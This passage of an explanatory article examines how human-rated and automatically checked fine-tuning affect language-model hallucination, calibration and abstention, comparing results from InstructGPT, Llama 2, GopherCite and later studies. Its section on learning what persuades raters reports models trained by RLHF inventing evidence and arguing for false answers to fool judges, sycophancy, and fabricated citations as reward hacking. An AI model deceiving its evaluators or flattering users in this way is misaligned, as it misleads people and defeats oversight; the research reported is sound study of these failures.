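This is weaker evidence against human ratings than it appears. In the preference stage, the model judged its own answers, without human ratings. Only Llama-2-Chat learned from human ratings. Meta has not released that data, and no version of the model without the ratings was available for comparison. The pretrained model also had five example biographies in its prompt, which may have led it to write shorter texts.

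Results on the other tests were less consistent. On 241 general requests that called for facts, preference training raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6%. On a third set, it lowered precision from 54.4% to 52.9%. On both sets, the answers became longer and contained more correct facts and more wrong ones. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues found no significant differences between the models, so the gains OpenAI reported on that test do not appear with every model and format.

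Lin and colleagues suspected that imitation teaches a model to state facts it does not know, and that preference training rewards longer answers. Their modified procedure, which included an automated fact-checker, raised Llama 2's precision on biographies to 47.9%, still below the pretrained model's 53.1%. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* also identifies new facts in imitation data as a major source of errors.

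The finished InstructGPT model, which was trained on ratings that did come from people, also hallucinated more than the version from its imitation stage. The tasks were different, since InstructGPT had a source text to work from, but in both experiments the answers that judges preferred contained more false statements.

### Confidence after training

A model's confidence can also become a less reliable sign of whether its answers are right. OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was significantly worse after fine-tuning.

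*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) interprets the change as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations. But the paper also points out that a model may be well calibrated when it chooses among four given options and not when it writes freely. OpenAI also did not publish GPT-4's hallucination rates in free text from before and after the training.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that training on instructions and human feedback still damages calibration in models newer than GPT-4, even when accuracy improves. Models trained this way are also significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies the same answer.

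If a model assigns 95% confidence to both its good and its bad answers, no confidence threshold will make it abstain from only the bad ones. GopherCite avoided some of this difficulty by using a separate reward model to determine when to answer.

### Error rates in 2026

Models now make far fewer errors on short factual questions than any of the systems above. GPT-5-mini is not among the strongest current models, but its results in the 2026 experiment by Xu and colleagues correspond to error rates of 1.7% on SimpleQA Verified and 13.3% on FACTS Search. The second rate is nearly eight times the first, so a single "hallucination rate" means little without the name of the test.

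Neither figure measures the effect of human ratings. A finished model's score depends on its pretraining, every later stage of training, any tools it can use and how often it declines to answer. Rewards based on reference answers may also have contributed, since they suit short questions with one correct answer. A low error rate on such questions is also weak evidence of how many false claims the model would make in a long biography.

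To measure the effect of human ratings alone, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the ratings and one without. Both copies would need to be given the same questions and search tool, and to attempt the same share of the questions. The 2022 figures for InstructGPT come closer to this comparison than any score for a finished model, because they include results for the model after imitation training but before training on ratings.

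### Results compared

The table puts the main results side by side. "With ratings" means reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling or direct training on human preferences or corrections.

| System and measure | Before fine-tuning | Imitation only | With ratings | Other influences on the result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| InstructGPT: answers with made-up details (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% | GPT-3 could not follow instructions well |
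| InstructGPT: TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% | Smallest model did not improve |
| WebGPT: TruthfulQA, true and informative | lower | – | 54% | Search; different grading |
| WebGPT: preferred to imitation model | – | 50% (by definition) | 58% (reinforcement learning), 68% (best of 64) | Best-of-64 visits more web pages |
| GopherCite: factual questions, plausible and supported | – | 50.4% | 60.9% (reinforcement learning), 80.0% (best of 64) | Search throughout; imitation used approved answers |
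| GopherCite: the same, declining about 30% | – | – | 90% | Abstention |
| GPT-4: multiple-choice exams | 73.7% | – | 74.0% | Fine-tuning also used automated rewards |
| RLHF-V: answers with any hallucination (lower is better) | 74.7% | – | 55.5% | Extra labelled data; no image cropping |
| Llama 2: factual precision of biographies | 53.1% | 44.7% | 33.2% (Llama-2-Chat) | Meta used different data; example biographies in the first prompt |

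## Why do factual errors remain after this training?

Factual errors remain partly because ratings can't give a model knowledge it lacks, and partly because guessing often earns more reward on average than admitting ignorance. Raters also approve some false answers because the answers sound convincing or include a quotation. More careful rating would reduce only some of these errors. The rest depend on how the developer sets the reward, what the model learned in pretraining and what it can look up.

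### Rare facts

Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's factual precision in biographies fell from 80% to 16% as the people described appeared less often in pretraining text. The figures are from 2023, but such a gap would be hard to close with ratings in any model. If a rater rejects a wrong birthday for one little-known cricketer, the model gets no information about another's. The 20,000 checked biographies in the cost illustration would cover 20,000 people at most. Training can teach the model a habit that carries over to other people, such as leaving out exact dates for anyone obscure, but it won't teach the model those dates.

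Factual errors remain even when a system can search. PerplexityAI could look people up, and everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page, so copying the right page would have earned a perfect score. It scored 71.5%, and its precision for the most obscure people was half its precision for the best-known. In a third of the errors that Min and colleagues examined, a single Wikipedia sentence directly contradicted the system's words. For example, the system wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been his league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week.

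Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggested that biographies tend to open with facts that appear often in the pretraining text, such as nationality and profession, and that an early error can lead to later ones. A developer who tests a model only on short answers will miss these errors.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

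Kalai and colleagues offer a theory of why a pretrained model makes such errors even if its training text contains none. They compare answering a question with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a test set in which half the answers are valid and half are random false ones. The language model can sort them if we count an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false answers to a question. Kalai and colleagues proved that

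$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own answers that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the test set that it sorts wrongly, and $|V|$ is the number of valid answers to a question. For a birthday, there are two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, so the middle term is tiny. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes answers above the probability cut-off and how often such answers occur in the training text. If $\delta$ is small, a model that sorts 10% of birthdays wrongly will give false answers at least about 19% of the time.

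Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if multiplying the probabilities of all the answers above the cut-off by some factor would improve the model's predictions, further pretraining would make that change. Later training has other goals and can make $\delta$ large. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models.

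A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Paper close reading: "Why Language Models Hallucinate"*, doubts that this explains most hallucinations. Its author had read only the paper's abstract and introduction, but suspected that the proof uses a simple conversion that works for any text generator, and wasn't sure purely random facts were the main cause.

The rarity of facts does not easily explain why models have often made up references, since books and articles usually appear in many places, such as CVs, web pages and other papers' bibliographies. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They give letter counting as another example of a model poorly suited to its task. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which reaches the model as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, DeepSeek-V3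 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly found one, so this error could be removed without teaching the model any new fact.

### What raters cannot know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning can itself teach a model to hallucinate. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he gave the example of a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model already knows the film from pretraining, the example teaches it to answer with what it knows, but if it has never come across the film, the same example teaches it to give a title without knowing one. The person who writes or rates the answer sees a correct reply in both cases and can't tell which behavior the model will learn.

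A trainer can also make the reverse mistake of writing "I don't know" for a question the model could answer correctly, which trains the model not to answer it.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this idea with Llama 2 and trivia questions. To estimate how unfamiliar a question was, they had the pretrained model answer it 12 times and counted the wrong answers. They then trained three versions by imitation:

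- With the correct answer to every question as the target, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, it gave that reply more often as the questions became less familiar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" targets, but not matched to what the model knew, its behaviour did not vary with familiarity.

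Training examples of abstention therefore have to use questions that the model can't answer, and a human trainer can't identify those questions by reading them.

Training a model on new information can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later, according to Kalai and colleagues' summary of *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024). A developer might therefore avoid some of the increase by stopping training early.

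Schulman himself gave the best reply to his argument. If a model guesses during reinforcement learning on subjects it can't answer reliably, many of the guesses will be wrong. A reward that reflects this can teach it when to abstain, without anyone having to work out in advance which questions it can answer. But the judge must be able to identify the wrong guesses, and a reward model may be unreliable on the same subjects. Kang and colleagues found that reward models tend to give unfamiliar questions whatever score was usual for unfamiliar examples in their own training. If those examples were all correct, the reward model tends to approve any unfamiliar claim. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates, so they designed reward models that score unfamiliar claims cautiously, which made training for accuracy more effective.

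### When guessing pays

Whether a model should guess depends on three rewards. Let $a$ be the reward for a correct answer, $b$ the reward for a wrong one and $c$ the reward for abstaining. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $pa + (1-p)b$ on average. That is more than $c$ when

$$p > \frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

If a correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 1, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $(1+1)/(2+1)$, or two-thirds. This threshold drops to zero if a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

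| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

The second row is the rule that the SAT, an American university entrance test, used until 2016. A blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time, so it gained nothing on average. The two rows with a threshold of 75% show that a developer can either punish errors or reward abstention. Kalai and colleagues write the threshold for an error penalty of $L$ as $L/(1+L)$. (Their 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

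Kang and colleagues showed that these reward values change what a model learns. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with four possible answers and an extra option for abstaining. Both versions received 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The first received −3 for abstaining and the second received 0, so their confidence thresholds for answering were zero and 60%. Guessing at random among the four answers earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the first version increasingly guessed at random and the second increasingly abstained. The same happened with trivia questions without answer options.

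In human-rated training, these three numbers come from the raters' choices rather than being set directly. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 80% of the time, and a correct answer to "I don't know" 75% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct answer scores 1.39 above the wrong one and 1.10 above the abstention, so the abstention scores 0.29 above the wrong answer. A model trained on these ratings does best by answering whenever its chance of being correct is above 0.29/1.39, or about 21%, even if it is probably wrong. If the raters liked abstention no more than a wrong answer, this threshold would be zero.

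A threshold of 75% would require very different raters. For example, they might prefer a correct answer to an abstention only 73% of the time, but prefer an abstention to a wrong answer 95% of the time. To do that, they would have to recognise nearly every wrong answer and be willing to reward an unhelpful reply.

Schulman also complained that rankings record which answer is better but not by how much. The difference between two answers' scores from a reward model reflects how reliably raters prefer one to the other, rather than how much better it is. An obvious spelling mistake that every rater notices could therefore lower an answer's score more than a dangerous drug dose that most of them miss.

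### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers create the same incentive when they use test scores to choose training data, methods and models. Of the ten influential tests they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

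They illustrated the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

(GPT-5-mini did far better on the related SimpleQA Verified in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, presumably because it could search the web.)

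o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. With one point deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. In the last row, where GPT-5-mini had to answer, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, but only about six of those were right, so it had lost little by abstaining. Even when it could abstain, though, it was wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer.

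Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this with four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose. But because they were overconfident, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than never answering. Ordinary users also rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

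The LessWrong post raises a good objection to the claim that tests make hallucinations persist. The leading models hallucinate much less than they used to, while their test scores have continued to rise. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday for the post, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both answered that they did not know. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini also supports the objection, because the model was less accurate than the older o4-mini on the test used to compare them, which shows that developers can resist the pressure to raise accuracy scores.

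According to the post, a model's uncertainty is only part of the problem. A human grader or a reward model can approve a plausible falsehood even when the language model has the information to answer correctly. New scoring rules would not prevent this, because the grader would give the false answer the points meant for a correct one.

### Learning what persuades raters

If raters approve some false answers, training can make a model better at writing answers like them. One form of this is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, such as agreeing with a user who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic, and that people sometimes approve flawed answers that flatter them. However, in their tests of whether the model could mislead people, the prompt told it to deceive them.

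*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect without any instruction to deceive. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

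Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one trained on the general preferences of users on the website Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they used a substitute based on how people check code. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

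Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers, and ten students judged the programs. The judges had three minutes per reading answer and ten per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
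| Reading, judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. Judges who read the second reading model's arguments had an error rate of 58.5% when choosing between two answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The trained models picked out convenient evidence or invented it, and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model's code became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

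The short time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead. But Wen and colleagues based the reward for this task on judgements from people who had no time limit, and the judges' error rate still rose more with that reward than with one based on general preferences. Careful ratings did not prevent the problem, perhaps because the reward model learned them imperfectly. The reading task also tested arguments about a supplied text, so it does not show how often training makes a model invent facts from memory.

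*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studied fabrication more directly, using 900 questions about US court cases, scientific papers and medical research to compare open models at different stages of training. Pretrained models fabricated citations at a rate of 4.8%, and models with further training did so at a rate of 56.7%. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models. Asking for a longer answer instead had a smaller effect, so length explains only part of the increase.

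Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, but not on whether the sources existed. It ranked the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A hurried rater who counts references might make the same choice.

This suggests, but does not prove, that ratings cause fabrication. The further training included imitation as well as preferences, and a model may invent citations simply because it has learned to follow instructions and the user asked for some. Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting the data, that fabrication would rise most on questions where inventing a source was most tempting, but it did not. The measured fabrication rates may also be too high, because the automated judge sometimes failed to find real works. Settling the question would require training the same model with different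 rewards.

### Supported but false

A rater can follow the instructions correctly and still reward a false answer if the evidence is wrong, as happened with at least 37% of GopherCite's answers on TruthfulQA. This should happen less often on questions that don't target popular myths.

Min and colleagues accepted this limitation when they defined factual precision, partly because sources can conflict. For example, Wikipedia's text said that the film *Kick* had won Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a first-time director, but a table listed only one, and the news article cited for the statement did not support it. A checker who read only that sentence would have marked the false claim as supported.

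Retrieved text can also mislead when a model removes its context. In a biography of Chadwick Boseman, PerplexityAI repeated a journalist's praise of him as if it were a fact. The quotation was real, but Wikipedia does not itself assert what the journalist said.

Raters can reduce this gap by judging the source as well as the quotation, as WebGPT's labellers did. That helps when a more reliable source exists and the rater can find it. If every available source repeats the same mistake, a person and an automated fact-checker will both reward it.

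### What better ratings would change

Better ratings would help most with the errors that raters miss because an answer is persuasive or its sources are misleading. Raters with more time, better evidence and some knowledge of the subject would approve fewer false answers. The developer would still need a reward model that can recognise the same errors, and automated fact-checkers are vulnerable to reward hacking too.

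More ratings of the same kind would do little to reduce guessing. If raters penalise "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, the model will learn that preference more accurately from a larger dataset. The developer has to change the instructions or the reward so that "I don't know" scores well above a wrong answer. The developer also has to test the model, for instance by asking it the same question many times, to find out which questions it can answer reliably.

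If a fact is missing from both the model and its sources, a reward can't supply it and can only change whether the model guesses. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes models that abstained more often after training with an automated reward. When they were then required to answer every question in PopQA, a set of factual questions, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before the training. The models had not lost knowledge by learning to abstain, but they still got about four in five questions wrong.

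## Which factual questions have an automatically checkable answer?

A program can check a factual answer if the question has one correct answer that is short, stable and on record before training starts. Many names, dates and numbers meet these conditions, but biographies, medical explanations and historical disputes do not. Training on checkable questions helps a model recall facts it has already partly learned. It can also make the model guess more, because the simplest version of the reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

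### Four answers to one question

Suppose a developer has the question "In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" and the reference answer "1911". The model answers four times, with 1911, 1903, 1910 and 1911. A program compares each answer with the reference and gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

The training algorithm then compares each score with the group's average. If answer $i$ has score $r_i$ and there are $n$ answers, its advantage is

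$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

The average reward here is 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The algorithm adjusts the model in the direction $\sum_i A_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$, which makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been +0.75 and the others would have had −0.25 each. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the question would not change the model.

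*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training an open model, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It kept the usual objective of human-rated fine-tuning, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each answer's reward with a group average. According to *Chart Specification* (2026), DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards to teach step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and programming.

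Researchers still use variants of this procedure in 2026. The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which turns ±0.5 into ±1 in the example and gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) kept the division and drew 16 answers per question. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) left it out and drew eight. Newer variants change other details, such as how the algorithm samples training questions.

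### What makes an answer checkable

The program needs four things:

- **One correct answer.** Canberra is the only capital of Australia, but there are many good introductions to Curie's work.
- **Stability.** Curie's birth year will not change, but Canberra's population will.
- **A short answer.** A program can compare two years, but not two explanations of radioactivity.
- **A known answer.** Somebody must have recorded it before training begins.

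Even short answers can be hard to compare. If the reference is "7 November 1867", a program that requires identical text will reject "November 7, 1867". To measure how much this matters, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on other questions from the collection. In one version of the training, a program looked for an exact match, and in the other, a language model decided whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

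| Model | Accuracy before | After training with exact matching | After training with a model as judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 30.2% | 32.1% | 46.4% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 22.8% | 24.2% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 21.4% | 25.1% | 34.1% |

Training with exact matching raised test scores by about two percentage points on average, and training with the model judge raised them by 14. The same judge graded the test, which could have favoured the models trained with it. But when people checked 200 of its verdicts, they agreed with 92% of them, and the judge had not accepted any answer that they rejected.

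A cheaper solution is to store several acceptable forms of each answer. Fan and colleagues matched answers against such a list and also got large gains, although their reward had other parts.

The next table applies the four conditions to seven requests.

| Request | Condition it fails | Can a program check it? | Can a human rater judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: "What is 17 × 24?" | None | Yes, and it can calculate the reference answer itself | Yes, with a calculator |
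| A date: "When was Marie Curie born?" | None | Yes | Yes, after a quick search |
| A biography of Curie | No single correct text; too long | Only by asking separate questions about her life | Yes, claim by claim |
| A medical explanation: "Why don't antibiotics cure a cold?" | Too long; many good versions | No, but a model can apply an expert's scoring guide | Yes, with medical knowledge |
| A recent event: "Who won yesterday's election?" | Not known when the developer wrote the questions | Only if the developer keeps adding answers | Yes, if reliable reports exist |
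| A disputed history: "Why did the Roman Empire fall?" | No agreed answer | No | In part: the dates and quotations, but not the conclusion |
| A private document: "What notice does my lease require?" | Only the user has the lease | Only for sample leases that the developer owns | Only if the user shares the lease |

Human raters can judge something in every row. A program can fully check only the first two rows, but it can do so as often as the developer likes at almost no cost.

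### How much of what people ask is checkable?

In mid-2025, about 24% of ChatGPT messages were requests for information, 29% were requests for practical guidance and 24% were about writing, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Another 4.2% were about programming, where a program can often check the result by running tests.

Most checkable factual questions probably fall into the category "specific info", which makes up 18.3% of conversations in OpenAI's usage study, as cited by *How2Everything* (2026). Not all of these questions have short, stable answers. If half do, reference answers could directly cover about 9% of conversations. Tutoring, at 10.2%, would add some mathematics problems and quiz questions.

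Requests for information or guidance together made up 53% of ChatGPT's use, and human raters could judge factual accuracy in most of them. Raters could also check some of the writing, such as a summary of a supplied article. By this rough estimate, people could judge about six times as much of ChatGPT's use as a program could, though a developer may not be able to afford to have them do so.

The proportions differ between countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in samples from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and that health and wellness was the most common personal topic in all four. A health question usually needs an explanation, and the right advice may depend on the person.

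*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Writing was the largest category of use, and translation was the most common single task. When users mentioned Australia, they often asked about local laws, regulators and public services. Some of those questions have short answers, but a developer would need a separate answer key for each country and need to update it whenever the rules changed. WildChat users may also be unusual, since *How2Everything* found that their requests differ systematically from those on ChatGPT.

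These shares describe only what each method can judge directly. Training on a small set of checkable questions could still improve answers to other requests.

### Who writes the reference answers?

For most facts, checkable rewards still have a data-collection cost, because somebody has to write the question, find the answer and make sure there is only one. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) states that checkable rewards eliminate the data-collection cost of human feedback, which is true of arithmetic, where the program can compute the answer.

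The developer saves money by using each reference answer many times. Suppose a person paid $20 an hour takes ten minutes to write and source one question. Ten thousand questions would then cost about $33,000. In the training run used in the cost illustration, the model writes 512,000 answers, or about 51 per question. The questions would therefore cost 6.5 cents per judged answer, compared with $4 for having a person check a biography. Existing question sets can reduce the cost further. Yang and colleagues trained on up to 10,000 questions from each of the collections they used, which other researchers had already published.

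Answer keys also need maintenance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Less than a year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy. A training set loses value in the same way, because a question the model always answers correctly produces no update.

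*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the key advantage of automatically checkable rewards over human-rated fine-tuning is that they avoid reward-model error. For factual questions, however, the answer key can contain errors of its own. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured one such error rate in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They had language models alter mathematics problems to make them unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number, and two of the researchers then reviewed 300 random samples. OpenAI's o3-mini had produced a properly unanswerable problem 87% of the time and GPT-4o 67%, so labelling all the altered problems "unanswerable" would have been wrong for 13% and 33% of them. The reviewers often disagreed before discussing the cases, with an agreement score of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

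Those rates apply to questions that a model altered, which are probably less reliable than a carefully written human answer key. But human labels contain errors too. Huang and colleagues' review of Factcheck-Bench implies that about 11% of its human labels were wrong or belonged to ambiguous claims.

A wrong reference answer does more harm if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer. If a typing error in the key puts Curie's birth in 1687, all the model's answers will probably score zero and the question will have no effect on training. If the key gives Sydney as Australia's capital and one of the model's four answers is "Sydney", that answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and the three correct answers get −0.25 each. The most harmful errors in an answer key are therefore popular misconceptions, which human raters are also likely to share.

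### Scoring guides written by experts

A medical explanation has no single reference answer, but a doctor can write a rubric in advance, which lists what a good explanation should contain. For the question about antibiotics and colds, the rubric might give points for explaining that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics act on bacteria, and deduct points for advising the user to finish an old prescription. A language model then reads each answer and decides which criteria the answer meets.

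Rubrics combine features of human rating and checkable rewards. An expert supplies the judgement, but once per question instead of once per answer. If a doctor earning $100 an hour spends an hour on a rubric that scores 51 answers, each answer costs about $2, plus computation. Having the same doctor spend nine minutes on each answer would cost $15 per answer. The reward is not strictly automatic, because the model that applies the rubric can misread an answer.

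Most published evidence on rubrics comes from tests, but developers can also use rubric scores as training rewards. OpenAI's HealthBench test has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that longer answers can score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion, so it adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. Without such an adjustment, a model in training could raise its reward by writing more, even if the extra text wasn't useful.

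A rubric can also miss errors that its writer did not anticipate. An answer about antibiotics could meet every criterion and still cite a clinical trial that never took place. To catch such errors, the current version of Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, separately checks each document against its sources. Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. A developer who trains with rubrics would need a similar check, and would again bear the cost of verifying individual claims.

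### Recall of facts outside the training questions

Training with reference answers can improve recall of facts that the training questions never mention. Yang and colleagues removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, and training still raised accuracy by about 27% in relative terms across three models and three question sets. Training on one set also improved results on the others. A 72-billion-parameter model improved about as much as the small ones, from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions.

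The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, so better reasoning can't explain the gain. To find out where it came from, Yang and colleagues had each original model answer every question 128 times. They then looked at questions that the model had originally got wrong:

- If the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 attempts, training corrected about 52% of the errors.
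- If it had never appeared, training corrected only 6% to 13%.

Given 256 attempts, the untrained models could usually produce the facts that the trained models gave on their first or second try. Yang and colleagues concluded that training mostly moved correct answers from the bottom of the model's list of likely answers to the top. This fits the earlier finding that rewards cannot supply missing facts, but it also shows that a wrong answer doesn't prove the fact is missing.

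The most useful training questions were those the model had never answered correctly in the 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full improvement. During training, the model occasionally gave the correct answer by chance, and the reward then made that answer more likely. A developer who discards questions because the model seems unable to answer them may therefore be discarding the most useful ones.

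Training made no meaningful difference on SimpleQA, where the original models answered only 4% to 5% of questions correctly. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of 16 answers will contain a correct one only about 15% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups.

Fan and colleagues got a similar result with a reward that also depended on the model's reasoning. Their system checked the final answer and counted how often the subject and object of each sentence appear near each other in Wikipedia. Pairs that never appeared together lowered the reward, and common pairs raised it slightly. A database can look up these counts in milliseconds, but they are only a rough sign of truth. In a manual check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more.

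All six trained models became more accurate on all five question sets. The average gain was 9.6 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 2.3 on SimpleQA. In the one model whose reasoning was also checked for facts, the number of supported facts per response rose from 1.29 to 1.44, while the number of unsupported facts stayed at about 0.25. Preference training had a worse effect on Llama 2's biographies, where wrong facts increased faster than correct ones. However, the reasoning passages were short, averaging fewer than two facts each, so the result may not hold for a full biography.

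Both studies trained models on factual questions. Much of the training that made automatically checkable rewards popular used mathematics and code instead, and its effects on factual answers look worse.

### When checkable rewards discourage abstention

Shi and colleagues trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so a guess could score higher than "I don't know" but never lower. Every problem had an answer, so the training data included no cases where abstaining was right.

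After training, the four models almost stopped abstaining on unanswerable word problems. One model's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three ended at 1% or less. The effect extended to factual questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Three of the models abstained on less than 10% of these and the fourth on 16%.

In one example, somebody erases one of a set of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the rest average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start with 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that condition, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its arithmetic was correct, but it presented its assumption as part of the problem.

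The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave 1 point for answering "I don't know" to those. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abstention on unanswerable word problems | 1% | 81% |
| Abstention on unanswerable factual questions | 1% | 94% |
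| Accuracy on school mathematics | 90% | 88% |
| Accuracy on a 40-question competition | 55% | 47% |

A small change in the training data therefore reversed most of the damage, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat. The smallest model needed 30% rather than 10%.

The 94% is less reassuring than it looks because the only tests with answerable questions were in mathematics. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored higher on the factual test. It is also easier to recognize that a question has no known answer, such as where aliens live, than to recognize that you don't know a recorded fact, such as a particular cricketer's birthday.

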